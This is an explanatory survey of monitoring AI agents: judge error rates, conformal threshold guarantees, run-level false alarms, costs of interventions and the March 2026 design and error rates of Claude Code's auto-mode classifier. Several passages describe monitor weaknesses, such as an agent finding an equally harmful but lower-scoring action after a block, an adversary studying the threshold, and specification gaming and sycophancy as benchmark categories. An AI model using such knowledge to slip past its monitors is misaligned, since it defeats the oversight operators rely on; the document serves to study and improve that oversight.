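Many judges return only a yes or a no, so their prompt and training fix the balance between missed violations and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this balance for 22 models used as yes-or-no judges. The benchmark has 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same request. The cases are of three kinds: breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers swayed by a hint or an opinion in the prompt (sycophancy and bias), and solutions that exploit a loophole in the task (specification gaming).

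The models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest miss rates but somewhat elevated false-alarm rates, while GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast were among the few models that balanced the two well.

This correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show the trade-off an operator would get by moving one judge's threshold. Some of the models have both higher miss rates and higher false-alarm rates than others. If a judge flags cases at random, its miss rate and false-alarm rate always add up to 100%. On Yang and colleagues' trend line, a model with a miss rate of 70% has a false-alarm rate of about 20%. These add up to 90%, so it does only slightly better than guessing.

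Prompting the judge to quote evidence for its verdict moved its operating point. It missed fewer breaches of safety rules but raised many more false alarms on the harmless responses. Asking for evidence helped little with sycophancy and bias, perhaps because no single passage shows that a hint has swayed an answer.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on different parts of a large training set that contained no specification gaming. Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

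| Training data | Insecure code | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% |
| Insecure code | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 21% / 67% | 7% / 89% |
| The whole training set | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% |

Training on insecure code made the judge nearly perfect at detecting insecure code. On specification gaming, the same training made it more lenient and slightly worse at telling violations from acceptable cases, with the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate rising from 84% to 92%. Training on sycophantic answers cut the miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 21%, but the false-alarm rate rose by about as much, so the sum stayed at 88%. An operator who looked only at the miss rate would have seen a large improvement, although by this measure the judge was no better at telling insecure code from secure code.

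### The thresholds that models apply by themselves

A model that decides whether to act or ask a person also has a threshold, even if nobody set it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in April 2026. Eight models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would call a comment toxic. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a certain credit score. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person.

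A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it hands over half of its decisions. Under the cost rule, each threshold would be right for one cost ratio, given in the last column.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a wrong action, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
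| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none fits |

(A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means that the model would hand over most decisions even if it were always right.)

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same developer, but their behavior implies penalties for mistakes that differ by a factor of about five. Size and model family did not predict the threshold. An operator who swaps models without changing the prompt may therefore get a very different number of interruptions.

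The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates from how often they handed over decisions when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for individual types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

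Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. When a wrong action cost four times as much as a handover, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time without being told the costs, 63.9% when told, and 78.8% when also allowed to reason at length. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the costs alone, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost raised its accuracy to nearly 100%, including on a data set it had not trained on.

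That last result shows little skill, because the prompt gave the model its accuracy and the cost ratio, and the model only had to multiply. When the accuracy figure was missing, the model made one up and was right about 84% of the time. Ordinary code can multiply two numbers without training, so the experiments are a good argument for asking the judge only for a probability and having software compare it with a threshold. The experiments concern models judging their own predictions, but a judge that answers "allow" or "block" makes the same kind of choice, and its implicit threshold may well vary as much.

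### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that misses 10% of the labelled violations may miss a larger share of new ones, partly by chance and partly because the operator picked the threshold that looked best on those labels. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this. They treat the judge as a black box, so its scores need not be calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that their guarantee holds however good or bad the model is.

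One such method is conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The operator defines a loss between 0 and $B$ for each labelled case and a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled cases, $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is their average loss at setting $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average loss. The second term adds a hypothetical case with the largest possible loss.

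To limit the miss rate, the labelled cases are violations, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and raising $\lambda$ means lowering the threshold. If the software misses $k$ of the $n$ violations, the condition becomes

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

To limit missed violations to 10%, an operator with 99 labelled violations lowers the threshold until the software misses at most 9 of them. To limit false alarms to 1% instead, an operator with 999 labelled harmless actions raises the threshold until the software stops at most 9 of them.

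The guarantee applies to the expected loss, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) averages over both the random choice of labelled cases and the new case. An operator has only one labelled set, which may be unrepresentative. If a threshold chosen this way misses 9 of 99 labelled violations, there is about a 46% chance that its true miss rate is above 10%.

*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos and others, gives a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true rate at the selected threshold is within the limit. The method tests each candidate threshold and accepts it only if the labelled data would be very unlikely were the threshold too lenient. Testing many thresholds increases the chance of accepting a bad one by luck, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. One way is to start with the most cautious threshold, relax it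 step by step and stop at the first one that fails the test.

With 99 labelled violations and a 10% limit on the miss rate, the software may miss only 4 if the limit must hold with 95% confidence, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. The stronger guarantee also needs more data. The table lists the smallest number of labelled violations that can support each limit, assuming the software misses none of them.

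| Limit on the miss rate | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample would need roughly 300,000 labelled actions to include 299 violations. An operator can collect violations faster by staging them or by searching high-scoring traffic, but the guarantee then applies to violations like those, which may be easier to catch than the rest.

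Neither method makes a judge more useful. With the constant judge from the first section, conformal risk control can keep the miss rate below 10% only by stopping every action. The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold still shows whether the judge is useful.

Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this condition, but the combined loss from misses and false alarms does not, because lowering the threshold prevents misses and adds false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that with a loss that violates this condition, the true average can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount, up to the largest possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one fix, which is to replace each case's loss at a given threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious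 one. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. It is useless for the combined loss if the most cautious threshold stops every action, because every harmless action then counts as a false alarm at every threshold.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, but its proof depends on stability, meaning how little the result changes when one labelled case is added or removed. Learn then Test also allows such losses because it tests each threshold separately, so it suits an operator who wants to limit the overall loss, or misses and false alarms together.

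### How an adapting agent breaks the guarantee

These guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new case were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption, but actions within a run violate it because each one depends on what came before. A thousand actions from ten runs can therefore be much less informative than one action from each of a thousand runs. An operator can partly fix this by treating each run as one case, with a loss of 1 if the judge misses any violation in it.

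An agent that reacts to the judge causes a more serious problem. Suppose 90 of the 99 labelled violations are of a kind that always scores above the threshold, and 9 are of a kind that always scores below it. Conformal risk control allows this threshold under a 10% limit on the miss rate. Once deployed, the agent has some actions blocked and tries other ways to finish its tasks. If half of its violations are now of the low-scoring kind, the miss rate is 50%. The calculation was correct, but the labelled cases came from an agent that had not been exposed to the judge.

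This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile. Claude Code prompts the agent to look for a safer path after a block, and the agent may find one, or it may find an equally harmful action that scores lower. Learn then Test doesn't protect against this because it relies on the same assumption about the data. Moving the threshold can change the agent's behaviour again, so labels collected under last week's threshold may not apply under this week's.

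The operator can reduce the problem by collecting labelled runs in a test environment with the judge switched on, so that the data include the agent's reactions to being blocked. This covers reactions that resemble those in the tests, but not an adversary who studies the final threshold and then chooses what to try.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the control to the agent instead. Its setting governs the distribution of the agent's actions, so the method controls changes in behaviour that would otherwise violate its assumptions. The expected loss may then rise and fall as the setting changes. The standard proof does not allow this, so the paper develops a method that does. An operator can use it only with control over how the agent chooses its actions, which is not available to those who rent a closed model and can only block its tool calls.

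## What repeated checks and interventions do to a whole run

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, and the judge scores each of them. A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one action can therefore mean that most runs are interrupted. An interruption can also make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have finished, and in several experiments this happened often enough to outweigh the benefits of intervening.

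### False alarms over a run

If each check has a false-alarm rate $f$ and the checks are independent, a harmless run of $n$ actions passes all of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check and its errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per check, or one in 3,900 harmless actions. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an operator would need to test the judge on about 11,700 labelled harmless actions and see no false alarms.

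In practice, the scores within a run are correlated because its actions often involve the same task and files. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms per run, which is $nf$, or 0.8 here, but it does concentrate them in fewer runs. Suppose 90% of harmless runs never trigger a false alarm, while the other 10% involve work that the judge is more likely to flag wrongly, such as database maintenance, and have a false-alarm rate of 4% per action. The overall rate is still 0.4%, but the software interrupts only about 10% of runs, on average eight times each. The database team would probably switch the judge off, even though most users would notice nothing.

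An operator can measure false alarms per run instead of guessing how scores within a run are correlated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest score in each harmless run and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. Limiting false alarms to 5% of harmless runs with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest score in any of them. Scores within a run can depend on one another in any way, because each run contributes a single number. But the labelled runs must resemble later ones, including in length, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

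Calibrating the score at each step does not reliably limit false alarms over a whole run. Sadhuka and colleagues had a second model estimate after each step whether an agent would answer a question correctly, and they stopped the run if the estimate fell too low. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining several facts. They wanted to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, but using the raw estimates stopped 60%. Recalibrating the estimates did not reliably keep false alarms within the 40% limit, because calibration concerns the average score, while the software acts on the lowest estimate in the run.

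### Scores that accumulate

A threshold on single actions can miss a run in which many actions are each slightly suspicious. Some monitors therefore keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades over time. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) found that such a monitor can end up either sounding the alarm almost constantly or staying silent, depending on how fast the agent works.

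Modgil's monitor tracks a modelled "frustration" score between 0 and 1. Fixed rules raise the score after events such as errors, and it then decays toward a resting value of 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action where the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, changing only the pause between actions. The last column shows results for a variant that raises an alarm only when the score crosses 0.7 from below.

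| Pause between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run | Median alarms, upward crossings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

During a one-second pause, the score loses only 0.5% of its excess over the resting value, so it climbs to the top and stays there. During a 60-second pause it loses 24%, and the evidence drains away faster than it arrives. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. Modgil's earlier paper, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), reports that a higher threshold only delays the first alarm. (The score never faded at all in that paper's replays, because of a software error that Modgil later found and turned into this experiment.)

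In live runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the median pause was 1.53 seconds, well within the range where the monitor alarms constantly. Modgil has since narrowed the claim, because frontier models in a production coding tool worked more slowly, and their shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to get stuck at the top of its scale. An operator who switches to a faster model could therefore make a quiet monitor alarm constantly without changing the monitor itself.

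Measuring time in actions removes the dependence on speed. Modgil tried a score that rises by 0.9 after an error, falls by 0.1 after any other action and raises an alarm at 1 or more. It gave identical alarms however long the pause, but typically 26 per run. A variant raises an alarm only when the score crosses the threshold from below, and resets only after the score drops below 0.5. This variant raised between 0 and 3 alarms per run in every condition. It is unclear whether those alarms come at useful moments. In the earlier paper, three trained annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance on when someone should step in.

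### Tests that bound false alarms over a run

Anytime-valid tests also accumulate evidence, but they limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it is. They work like a series of bets. The software starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each action that something is wrong with the run, at odds that would be fair if nothing were wrong. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of fair bets ever multiplying the stake by $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the software intervenes when the stake reaches 20, it interrupts at most 5% of harmless runs.

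Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, apply such a bet to coding agents. A simple rule flags some of the actions, for example those that repeat an earlier action and then fail. After each action, the software multiplies the stake by

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X}}{1-q+q\,e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $X$ is 1 if the rule flags the action and 0 if not, $q$ is the share of actions it flags in harmless runs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $q = 0.1$ and $e^{\lambda} = 4$, a flagged action multiplies the stake by 3.08 and any other action multiplies it by 0.77, so the average multiplier in a harmless run is 1. Three flags in a row raise the stake from 1 to 29 and trigger an intervention. After a single flag, five unflagged actions bring the stake back below 1. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of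 test to monitor autonomous systems such as robots. They point out that small warning signs add up when they persist but have little lasting effect when isolated, so the monitor doesn't treat every fluctuation as a problem.

That is also a weakness for an agent's judge, because after 100 unflagged actions in this example, the stake is so small that it would take 27 flagged actions in a row to reach 20. The test suits a run that is slowly going wrong, but a single irreversible command needs its own threshold. Ville's bound also requires that the chance of a flag on any action in a harmless run never exceeds 10%, whatever came before, and a long stretch of database maintenance could break that condition. Chen and colleagues therefore derive their limits from recorded runs, assuming that later runs resemble the recorded ones and that no single run has much influence on the rule.

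In one test, an agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B tried to fix bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The monitor saved 34% of the tokens and stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The published percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, so the true false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher.

It is not clear that betting catches more than a plain threshold on the most alarming score of the run. On HotpotQA, with the 40% limit on false alarms, Sadhuka and colleagues' accumulated betting test caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 36% for the plain threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found the two about equal on mathematics problems, where the plain threshold raised its alarms earlier. On two sets of harmful conversations and texts, betting caught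 more on one and the plain threshold on the other. The plain threshold is simpler, so an operator could reasonably start with it.

### Recovery and disruption

Even an accurate judge is useful only if the intervention it triggers improves the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a judge that predicts whether an agent will fail at its task. They trained the critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

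They compared each task with and without the critic, which gives three rates:

- the failure rate $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent fails without interventions
- the recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that become successes with interventions
- the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successes that become failures with interventions

Out of $N$ tasks, interventions rescue $prN$ and ruin $(1-p)dN$. The change in the success rate is therefore

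$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p > d/(r+d)$. As an agent gets better at its work, there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes that an intervention could ruin.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B. It had $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$, so

$$\Delta = 0.89\times 0.12-0.11\times 0.56 = 0.107-0.062 = 0.045$$

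Interventions ruined more than half of the successes, but so few runs succeeded that the formula still predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The break-even failure rate is $0.56/0.68$, or 82%. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, and undoing actions raised it to 7.9%. The pilot's disruption rate is very uncertain because, judging from the percentages, it is based on only 16 successful runs, 9 of which were disrupted.

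On HotpotQA the same agents usually succeed, and interventions never helped. The table shows success rates, with the critic's scores uncalibrated.

| Agent | No intervention | Undo | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

The critic's AUROC was 0.94 overall and 0.90 for MiniMax-M2.1, yet undoing this agent's actions cut its success rate from 64% to 38%. The three agents had very different rates of recovery and disruption. MiniMax recovered 12% of its failures and lost 35% of its successes, while GLM recovered 25% and lost 15%. (These rates are rough. The counts behind them would imply that interventions raised GLM's success rate by 14 points, which they did not.)

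All the harm on HotpotQA came from runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent answered correctly at once without interventions, but with the critic, the software intervened before the agent could answer. The agent then started a search, which set off further interventions until the run ended after 18 steps with no answer. For MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

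Delaying interventions until after the fifth step reduced the loss on HotpotQA but eliminated the gain on ALFWorld, where undoing only later actions gave a success rate of 4.3%, below the 5.8% without interventions. The best time to intervene therefore also depends on the task.

Better prediction would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% when the calibrated critic triggered them, and 49% when they happened equally often but at random steps. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, would have gained 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, although no real system can pick perfectly.

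### What calibrating the critic changed

Vasudev and colleagues calibrated the critic with temperature scaling, choosing a separate temperature for each agent and leaving the threshold at 0.6.

| Agent | Temperature | ECE before and after | Interventions per task before and after | Success with undo before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 8.81 | 35.5% → 15.0% | 2.50 → 0.73 | 70.3% → 68.7% |
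| Qwen-3-8B | 2.27 | 24.5% → 13.6% | 2.36 → 1.74 | 53.3% → 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1.05 | 13.3% → 12.9% | 2.78 → 2.71 | 38.0% → 38.5% |

Because the threshold did not change, calibration had the same effect as raising it. A calibrated score of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.97 for GLM, 0.72 for Qwen and 0.60 for MiniMax. The critic interrupted GLM far less often. MiniMax most needed fewer interruptions, but the critic interrupted it almost as often as before because the scores for MiniMax were already the best calibrated of the three. No change in success rate exceeded 5 points, the smallest change a test of this size can detect.

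On ALFWorld, where interventions helped, calibration slightly lowered Qwen's success rate, from 7.9% to 6.9% with undo and from 8.6% to 7.8% with warnings. Vasudev and colleagues explain that temperatures fitted on question-answering data suppressed useful interventions, though elsewhere they describe fitting the temperature on ALFWorld data. Differences of about one point could be chance, but the direction makes sense, since an agent that fails nine times out of ten has few successful runs for an interruption to spoil.

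### The same risk can call for opposite actions

Calibration can't fix this problem, because a failure score predicts only what will happen if the agent continues. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a given point and then tried each of three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case were spread over the same range of scores, so no threshold could separate them.

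A policy's regret is the average value it loses by not choosing the best action. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the agent's confidence score from 46.3% to 0.6% but left regret at 0.318. Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094, with the same inputs and the same type of model.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, the software could hand a run over to GPT-5.4. A policy triggered by the failure score handed over 48% of runs and succeeded on 37% of tasks. A policy trained on the results of handovers handed over 35% of runs and succeeded on 45% of tasks. The second policy also had more information than a single score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the intervention was only a second look by the same model.

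*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) makes the same point about restarts with a calculation. A monitor that predicts failure with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often restarted runs succeed. Both figures follow if 50 of every 100 runs would fail without the monitor. The monitor then stops and restarts 45 of those 50 runs, along with 5 of the 50 that would have succeeded. If no restart succeeds, the agent loses 5 successes. If 80% of the 50 restarts succeed, it gains 40 and loses 5, a net gain of 35.

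Restarts can help in practice. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail and restarted them, accepting that this would also stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts, 66.8% when the new run started from nothing, and 71.8% when the new run could look at the old run's edits and choose whether to use them. A false alarm here led only to a second attempt, which often succeeded, whereas in the MiniMax runs it often left the agent with no answer.

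### Robots that did better without a monitor

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested failure monitors on simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation's state at regular points, then returned to those points and tried different responses, running 128,340 continuations in total. They also calculated the penalty for stopping an attempt and starting again, counting a reset as 1 and the time of a typical successful attempt as 0.1.

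One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for a while. In one of the two main test settings, it caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping a failed attempt at that point saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded requires a reset and another try, equivalent to about 1.24 resets in total, so one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures. Since only 13.7% of attempts failed, the monitor could break even only with a false-alarm rate of 1.01% or less. The researchers had set its threshold for a rate of 5%, and on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. At that rate, over 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save the equivalent of 11 resets and waste the equivalent of 78.

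The other monitors did no better by this standard. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made 15 comparisons, each pairing a monitor with a set of attempts, and applied five measures of detection quality or timing to each. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases, but in none of the 15 comparisons was acting on the alarms clearly better than never intervening. In the two main settings, even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately could have a false-alarm rate of at most 2.0% to 3.3% before intervening became worse than never intervening.

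Running a fixed recovery movement instead of a full reset cut the extra penalty from intervening by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not clearly beat never intervening. When the researchers weakened the robot's control so that it failed more often, one monitor beat never intervening in three of six tests. This fits Vasudev and colleagues' formula, in which interventions help agents that usually fail.

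The detection scores were partly an artefact of attempt length. Every failure in the study was an attempt that ran out of time, so a monitor could score well just by flagging long attempts. When the researchers counted only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the movement-based monitor dropped from 0.98 to 0.64. Failures also wasted only time, whereas a monitor would be able to prevent more harm if the robot could break something.

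### Failed tasks and real violations

All these studies count failed tasks, but a judge that enforces a policy is meant to prevent violations, and stopping a real violation can be worth a failed task. For example, an agent that is about to delete a production database should be stopped, even if its task then fails. Vasudev and colleagues would count that intervention as a disruption if the deletion would have led to a correct final answer.

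The formula needs another term for this. Let $v$ be the share of runs in which an intervention prevents a violation, and $h$ the harm of a violation measured in failed tasks:

$$\text{net benefit} = p\,r-(1-p)\,d+v\,h$$

Suppose a judge lowers an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, as the critic did to MiniMax, and prevents a violation in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Applying the cost rule from the previous section to whole runs, the judge is worth using only if a violation does more harm than 260 failed tasks. That is probably true of leaking a customer database but probably not of reading a file outside the project folder.

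The disruption rates may not carry over either. The critic intervened two to three times per task before calibration, whereas a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would intervene by mistake an average of 0.8 times in a run of 200 actions. It would also flag a particular command, which an agent may find easier to work around than a general prediction of failure. An operator can measure the effect on their own agent by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the judge, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend. A pilot of that size will rarely contain a violation, so it can measure how much the judge disrupts the agent's work but not how many violations it prevents.

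Even the harm from intervening may be hard to estimate from a few runs. In Jain and Vedam's experiments, restarting one model after 16 steps seemed to raise its success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. With a second model, the same rule lowered the success rate by 42 points.

### What a false alarm costs under each intervention

| Intervention | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the alarm is right |
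|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent must find another way or give up | The violation doesn't happen |
| Undo | One lost step, plus any confusion it causes | The damage is reversed, if the action is reversible |
| Warn | A distraction that may change a correct plan | The action has already happened |
| Escalate | A person's time, while the agent waits | Depends on whether the reviewer recognises the violation |

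A false block can make the whole task fail when the agent has no other way to do it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how often robot agents complete harmless tasks with different safety filters. One agent completed 61.9% without a filter, 50.7% with a filter that wrongly flagged 18.1% of harmless instructions, and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8%. The two filtered results almost exactly match the rates expected if every wrongly flagged task failed (50.7% and 45.3%). A coding agent often has other ways to reach its goal, so a false block should reduce its completion rate less on average, unless the judge blocks the alternatives too. A limit on repeated denials, like the one in Claude Code, keeps a run from getting stuck when that happens.

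Undoing an action lets the agent try again, but on HotpotQA it lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 points, depending on the agent. It also requires software that can restore the earlier state, which is possible for a file edit but not for a sent email. The judge has to decide on irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

Although a warning stops nothing, on HotpotQA it lowered success more than undoing did for all three agents, by 3 to 29 points, though for GLM and Qwen the difference between the two could be chance. More detailed warnings were not reliably better. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that corrective messages that helped a weak coding agent made a strong one worse. Warnings are a poor choice for policy violations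 because they can disrupt a harmless run and cannot prevent a harmful action.

Escalating to a person disturbs the agent least. If the reviewer approves the action, the run continues unchanged except for the delay. But with 0.8 false alarms per run, 1,000 runs a day and five minutes per review, reviewers would spend about 67 hours a day on harmless actions. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) adds that repeated false warnings can erode people's trust in a monitor and make them less willing to respond to later warnings. Too many false alarms can therefore also raise the miss rate, because a tired reviewer may approve a real violation.

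## The action classifier in Claude Code as a deployed case

In Claude Code's auto mode, a judge that Anthropic calls a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates the launch to March 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the standard setting for new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Published estimates of the classifier's miss rate range from 5.7% to 81%. The classifier changed between some of these tests, but much of the difference comes from which actions each test included and what it counted as a violation.

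### Which actions the classifier reviews

Most of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three groups:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that match a permission rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code at all, such as one that permits every Python command.
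- File edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project folder and the launch of subagents (further agents that work for the first one).

The exemptions save time and money, but a narrow permission rule can still let through a harmful command that contains an option the user didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. Even with this setting on, ordinary edits in the project folder skip the classifier.

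### What the classifier reads

As in the first section's example, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already approved the action. It removes tool output because hostile instructions usually arrive there. (A separate detector scans that output and adds a warning before the agent reads it.)

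Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test set of real violations when it could read the agent's prose and the tool output. It missed the fewest violations when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine from its input whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Some context therefore has to reach the classifier another way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now runs a check before any command that might discard uncommitted work and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions.

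### A threshold made partly of words

The first stage of the classifier writes a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it passes an action, the action runs. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same input with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning, and decides whether the action runs.

Anthropic's published results contain only these verdicts, not violation scores, so nobody outside the company can compute the classifier's ECE or its miss rate at a different false-alarm rate. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) mentions approval thresholds that Claude Code sets for particular models, so the software may also apply a numerical cut-off. But an instruction to err toward blocking has the same effect as a low threshold, and users change the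 balance by writing more instructions.

Anthropic gives users four levels of control over the classifier, with all rules written in ordinary prose. Hard rules always block matching actions, while soft rules block them unless an exception applies or the user has asked for exactly that action. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Adding an exception raises the threshold for blocking one kind of action and adding a soft rule lowers it, but users must test to find out by how much.

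After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. Users can't change these limits. In March, an unattended run ended at that point. In the current design, as Anthropic describes it, such a run continues without the blocked action, so the agent can keep trying alternatives.

### Error rates by stage in March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real violations, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

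| | False alarms on real traffic | Misses on 52 real violations | Misses on synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

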